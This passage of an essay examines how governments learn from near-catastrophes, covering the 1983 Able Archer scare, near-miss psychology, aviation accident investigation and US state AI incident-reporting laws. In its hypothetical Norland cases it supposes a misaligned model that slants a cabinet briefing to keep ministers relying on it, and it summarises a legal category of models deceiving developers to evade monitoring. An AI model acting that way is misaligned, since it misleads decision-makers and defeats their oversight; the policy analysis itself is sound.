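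Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week, but his evidence is weaker on what happened lower in the chain of command. The most relevant Soviet military and KGB files are still closed, and the historian Vojtech Mastny points out that East Germany's secret police shredded many papers in 1989 but spared those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. American documents released in 2021 indicate that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. At such a moment, a frightened pilot or a crash on a runway could have been dangerous even if the Politburo was calm.

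Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, uses Miles's work to warn about judging one government's fears from another government's archives. The American advisers had interviewed no Soviet officials. Torigian also asks how severe a test the exercise was. Soviet observers recognised it as an annual event, so the fact that it did not lead to war is weak evidence of what a real surprise would have done in the same month. President Reagan's belief that Soviet leaders had been afraid helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, that lesson was useful even though it came partly from a scare that had not happened.

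The 1990 review also makes an argument that holds whoever is right about the facts. The advisers complained that the analysts of 1984 had picked one explanation and explained away evidence that did not fit. They wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and judge how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The table applies this method to the advisers' three explanations for Soviet behaviour, using invented figures.

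| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Expected harm of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against new American weapons | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle in Moscow | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear of an American attack | 10% | 100 | 10 |

Even if Miles's evidence had been available and had cut the probability of real fear to 1 per cent, that explanation would still have deserved the most attention. The weakness of this method is that an explanation can be very unlikely and still get the most attention if the possible harm is large enough. Analysts therefore also have to weigh the harm of acting on an explanation that turns out to be false. In November 1983 the precaution was to leave American forces as they were, which did very little harm. Cancelling every exercise would have done much more. The advisers thought the officers in charge had made the right choice,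 but from "instinct, not informed guidance".

### How near-misses come to look like successes

Officials who do know about a near-catastrophe may still learn the wrong thing from it. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students, NASA employees and contractors judged a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft after skipping a review and ignoring a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position, and some that the spacecraft was lost because the sun was not in that position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss, although he had made the same decisions in every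 version.

Another experiment tested whether near-misses change what people do. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and learned that there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Driving on therefore carried a 38 per cent chance of losing the rover. Half of the participants also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 per cent of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Both groups knew the official odds, so hearing about the earlier escapes seems to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

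A game about a rover is very different from a cabinet decision, and ministers might be more careful when lives are at stake. But a cabinet that narrowly voted against war after reading a slanted summary could easily credit its own judgement and keep using the software that produced it.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer safety from survival, because the real risk of a crisis is unknown. Suppose crises of a certain kind carry either a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, and the two figures initially seem equally likely. After one crisis ends in peace, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. It would take 31 peaceful endings to raise it to 95 per cent. A single escape is therefore almost no evidence that the danger is small, though a detailed account of how it came about may be very useful.

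In their 1991 article *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz consider how organisations can learn from very few events. They suggest treating what happened as one draw from many things that could have happened. An organisation can examine a single event in great detail, collect several interpretations of it, and study near-accidents and imagined histories alongside real ones. They also explain that a near-collision between aircraft is ambiguous because it may show "the reality of danger in the guise of safety", or it may show that pilots and controllers are good at avoiding collisions.

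March and his colleagues distinguish between learning that members of an organisation share and learning that is correct. A rich story about one event can spread widely because it is memorable. The tale of the lone officer who saved the world is an example, and the war scare of 1983 may be another. Comparing interpretations helps only if somebody looks for evidence that could distinguish between them.

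### Two mistakes about machines

The American advisers gave a computer too much of the blame for Moscow's alarm in the autumn of 1983. They treated the Soviet programme RYaN as a major factor. RYaN was supposed to detect preparations for a nuclear attack by having a computer analyse hundreds of signs, from crowded car parks in Washington to unusual blood drives. Miles found that it was still a research project at the time of Able Archer. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and its developers did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. If there was a danger that November, it came from what people believed and ordered, and switching off RYaN would not have removed it.

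Six weeks earlier, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system malfunctioned and reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, so NATO did not know about it when it rehearsed a nuclear war in Able Archer. Torigian suggests that the false alarm may reveal more than Able Archer does about how stable the situation was, because Soviet officers seem to have doubted their own system partly on the grounds that an attack was politically unlikely.

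Investigators of a crisis can wrongly blame an AI system or miss its contribution. Suppose that AI contributed to 10 out of 100 crises that ended in peace, and that investigators recognise its role in 80 per cent of those 10 cases but wrongly blame it in 20 per cent of the other 90. They will make 26 accusations, of which 8 are right and 18 are wrong, and will miss two real contributions. If they can re-run the stored system and thereby wrongly blame AI in only 5 per cent of the 90 cases, about two thirds of their accusations will be right.

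Both mistakes leave something dangerous in place. If an inquiry misses a slanted summary, the software that wrote it will write the next one, perhaps for several governments. If it blames the software when officials ignored a warning, those officials and their habits will remain for the next crisis, and the government may scrap a tool that was catching other errors. Investigators are more likely to avoid both mistakes if nobody asks them to name a single culprit.

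### How aviation investigators work

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board almost collided over Japan. A trainee controller had confused their flight numbers and told the wrong one to descend. The planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems instructed that plane to climb and the other to descend. The captain obeyed the controller, so both planes descended towards each other until he saw the other jet and dived to avoid it, injuring about a hundred people. Seventeen months later, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a Russian crew also followed a controller's instruction to descend when their system was instructing them to climb. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

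The German investigators described what the controller and the Russian crew had done. They also found that the controller had been working alone because his company tolerated the practice at night, and that the international rules on the avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. After the collision, the rules were changed to make clear that pilots must follow the system. Investigators could have learned from the near-miss over Japan well before the collision, but nobody had turned its lesson into a worldwide rule in time.

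This approach follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators must not apportion blame or liability. They may list contributing factors, which are acts, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. A small push such as the forged report in Norland, which raised the chance of war from 10 to 12 per cent, would count as a contributing factor even though the war would probably have happened without it.

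The annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, so that people have less to fear from telling the truth. This protection has limits, and Japanese prosecutors still charged the trainee controller and his supervisor over the near-collision. The country's supreme court upheld their convictions in 2010. Petrov later said that his superiors had reprimanded him over an incomplete logbook, which could discourage other duty officers from reporting false alarms.

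Since 1976, the United States has relied on confidential reports to learn about aviation incidents that only the people involved noticed. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Pilots can now report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them.

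Parts of this could work for secret military decisions. The American air force already holds two separate inquiries after a serious crash. One promises witnesses confidentiality and looks only for ways to prevent another crash, while the other gathers evidence for legal purposes and a public report. A government could do the same after a crisis, with investigators who can see secret files and the logs of any AI system. The 1990 review came close to this, since the advisers said they cared less about criticising the analysts' conclusions than about how the analysts had reached them. But it began more than five years after the events, and its findings stayed secret for another 25 years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) mentions a more modest step, a 2025 recommendation by the American government's audit office that the Defense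 Department find a way to share lessons from its new network for command decisions, in which AI is to help interpret incoming information.

Other features of aviation would be hard to copy. Airlines all gain by sharing what they learn about avoiding crashes, but a government that admits its warning system nearly failed reveals a weakness to its rivals. Aviation investigators can also compare thousands of similar flights, whereas each crisis is different. Promising not to assign blame makes little sense when the culprit is a forger, and Annex 13 itself requires investigators who suspect sabotage to inform the security authorities. The method is therefore much better suited to investigating a biased system or a careless official than a deliberate covert act.

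### What three American states require companies to report

Some AI companies now have a legal duty to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the developers of the most powerful models. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

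- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

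The law's broadest wording about causes is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law does not say how large a material contribution has to be. The definition does not seem to require proof that the harm would not have happened without the model, so a contribution with a probability of necessity well below one half might be enough.

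A model's small contribution to a foreign crisis would usually not meet another of the law's requirements. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Writing a misleading summary would not qualify unless a court decided that a system with its own aims had evaded its user's control. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

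| What happened in Norland | Would California's law require a report? |
|---|---|
| A foreign service used a model to forge the attack order, and war followed | Probably not, because forgery is not on the list |
| An unnoticed bias slanted the cabinet's summary, and war followed | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A misaligned model slanted the summary to keep ministers relying on it, and war followed | Perhaps, if this counts as evading its user's control |
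| The same model slanted the summary, but the cabinet chose peace | Only if it had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes |

Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law require actual harm, so the law covers few near-catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably have qualified only as a case of deceiving the developer, if at all.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. If a human's actions came between the model and the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in that harm, which would have given the supplier of a briefing system an easy defence. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and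 takes effect at the same time. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might notice that a company never tests its models for bias between countries, even if no single biased summary had to be reported.

All of this depends on the developer learning what its model did. A company whose model runs on a foreign ministry's own computers may never see the summary that reached the cabinet. Even if its engineers discovered the slant in a routine test after the crisis had ended peacefully, these laws would probably not require the company to disclose it.
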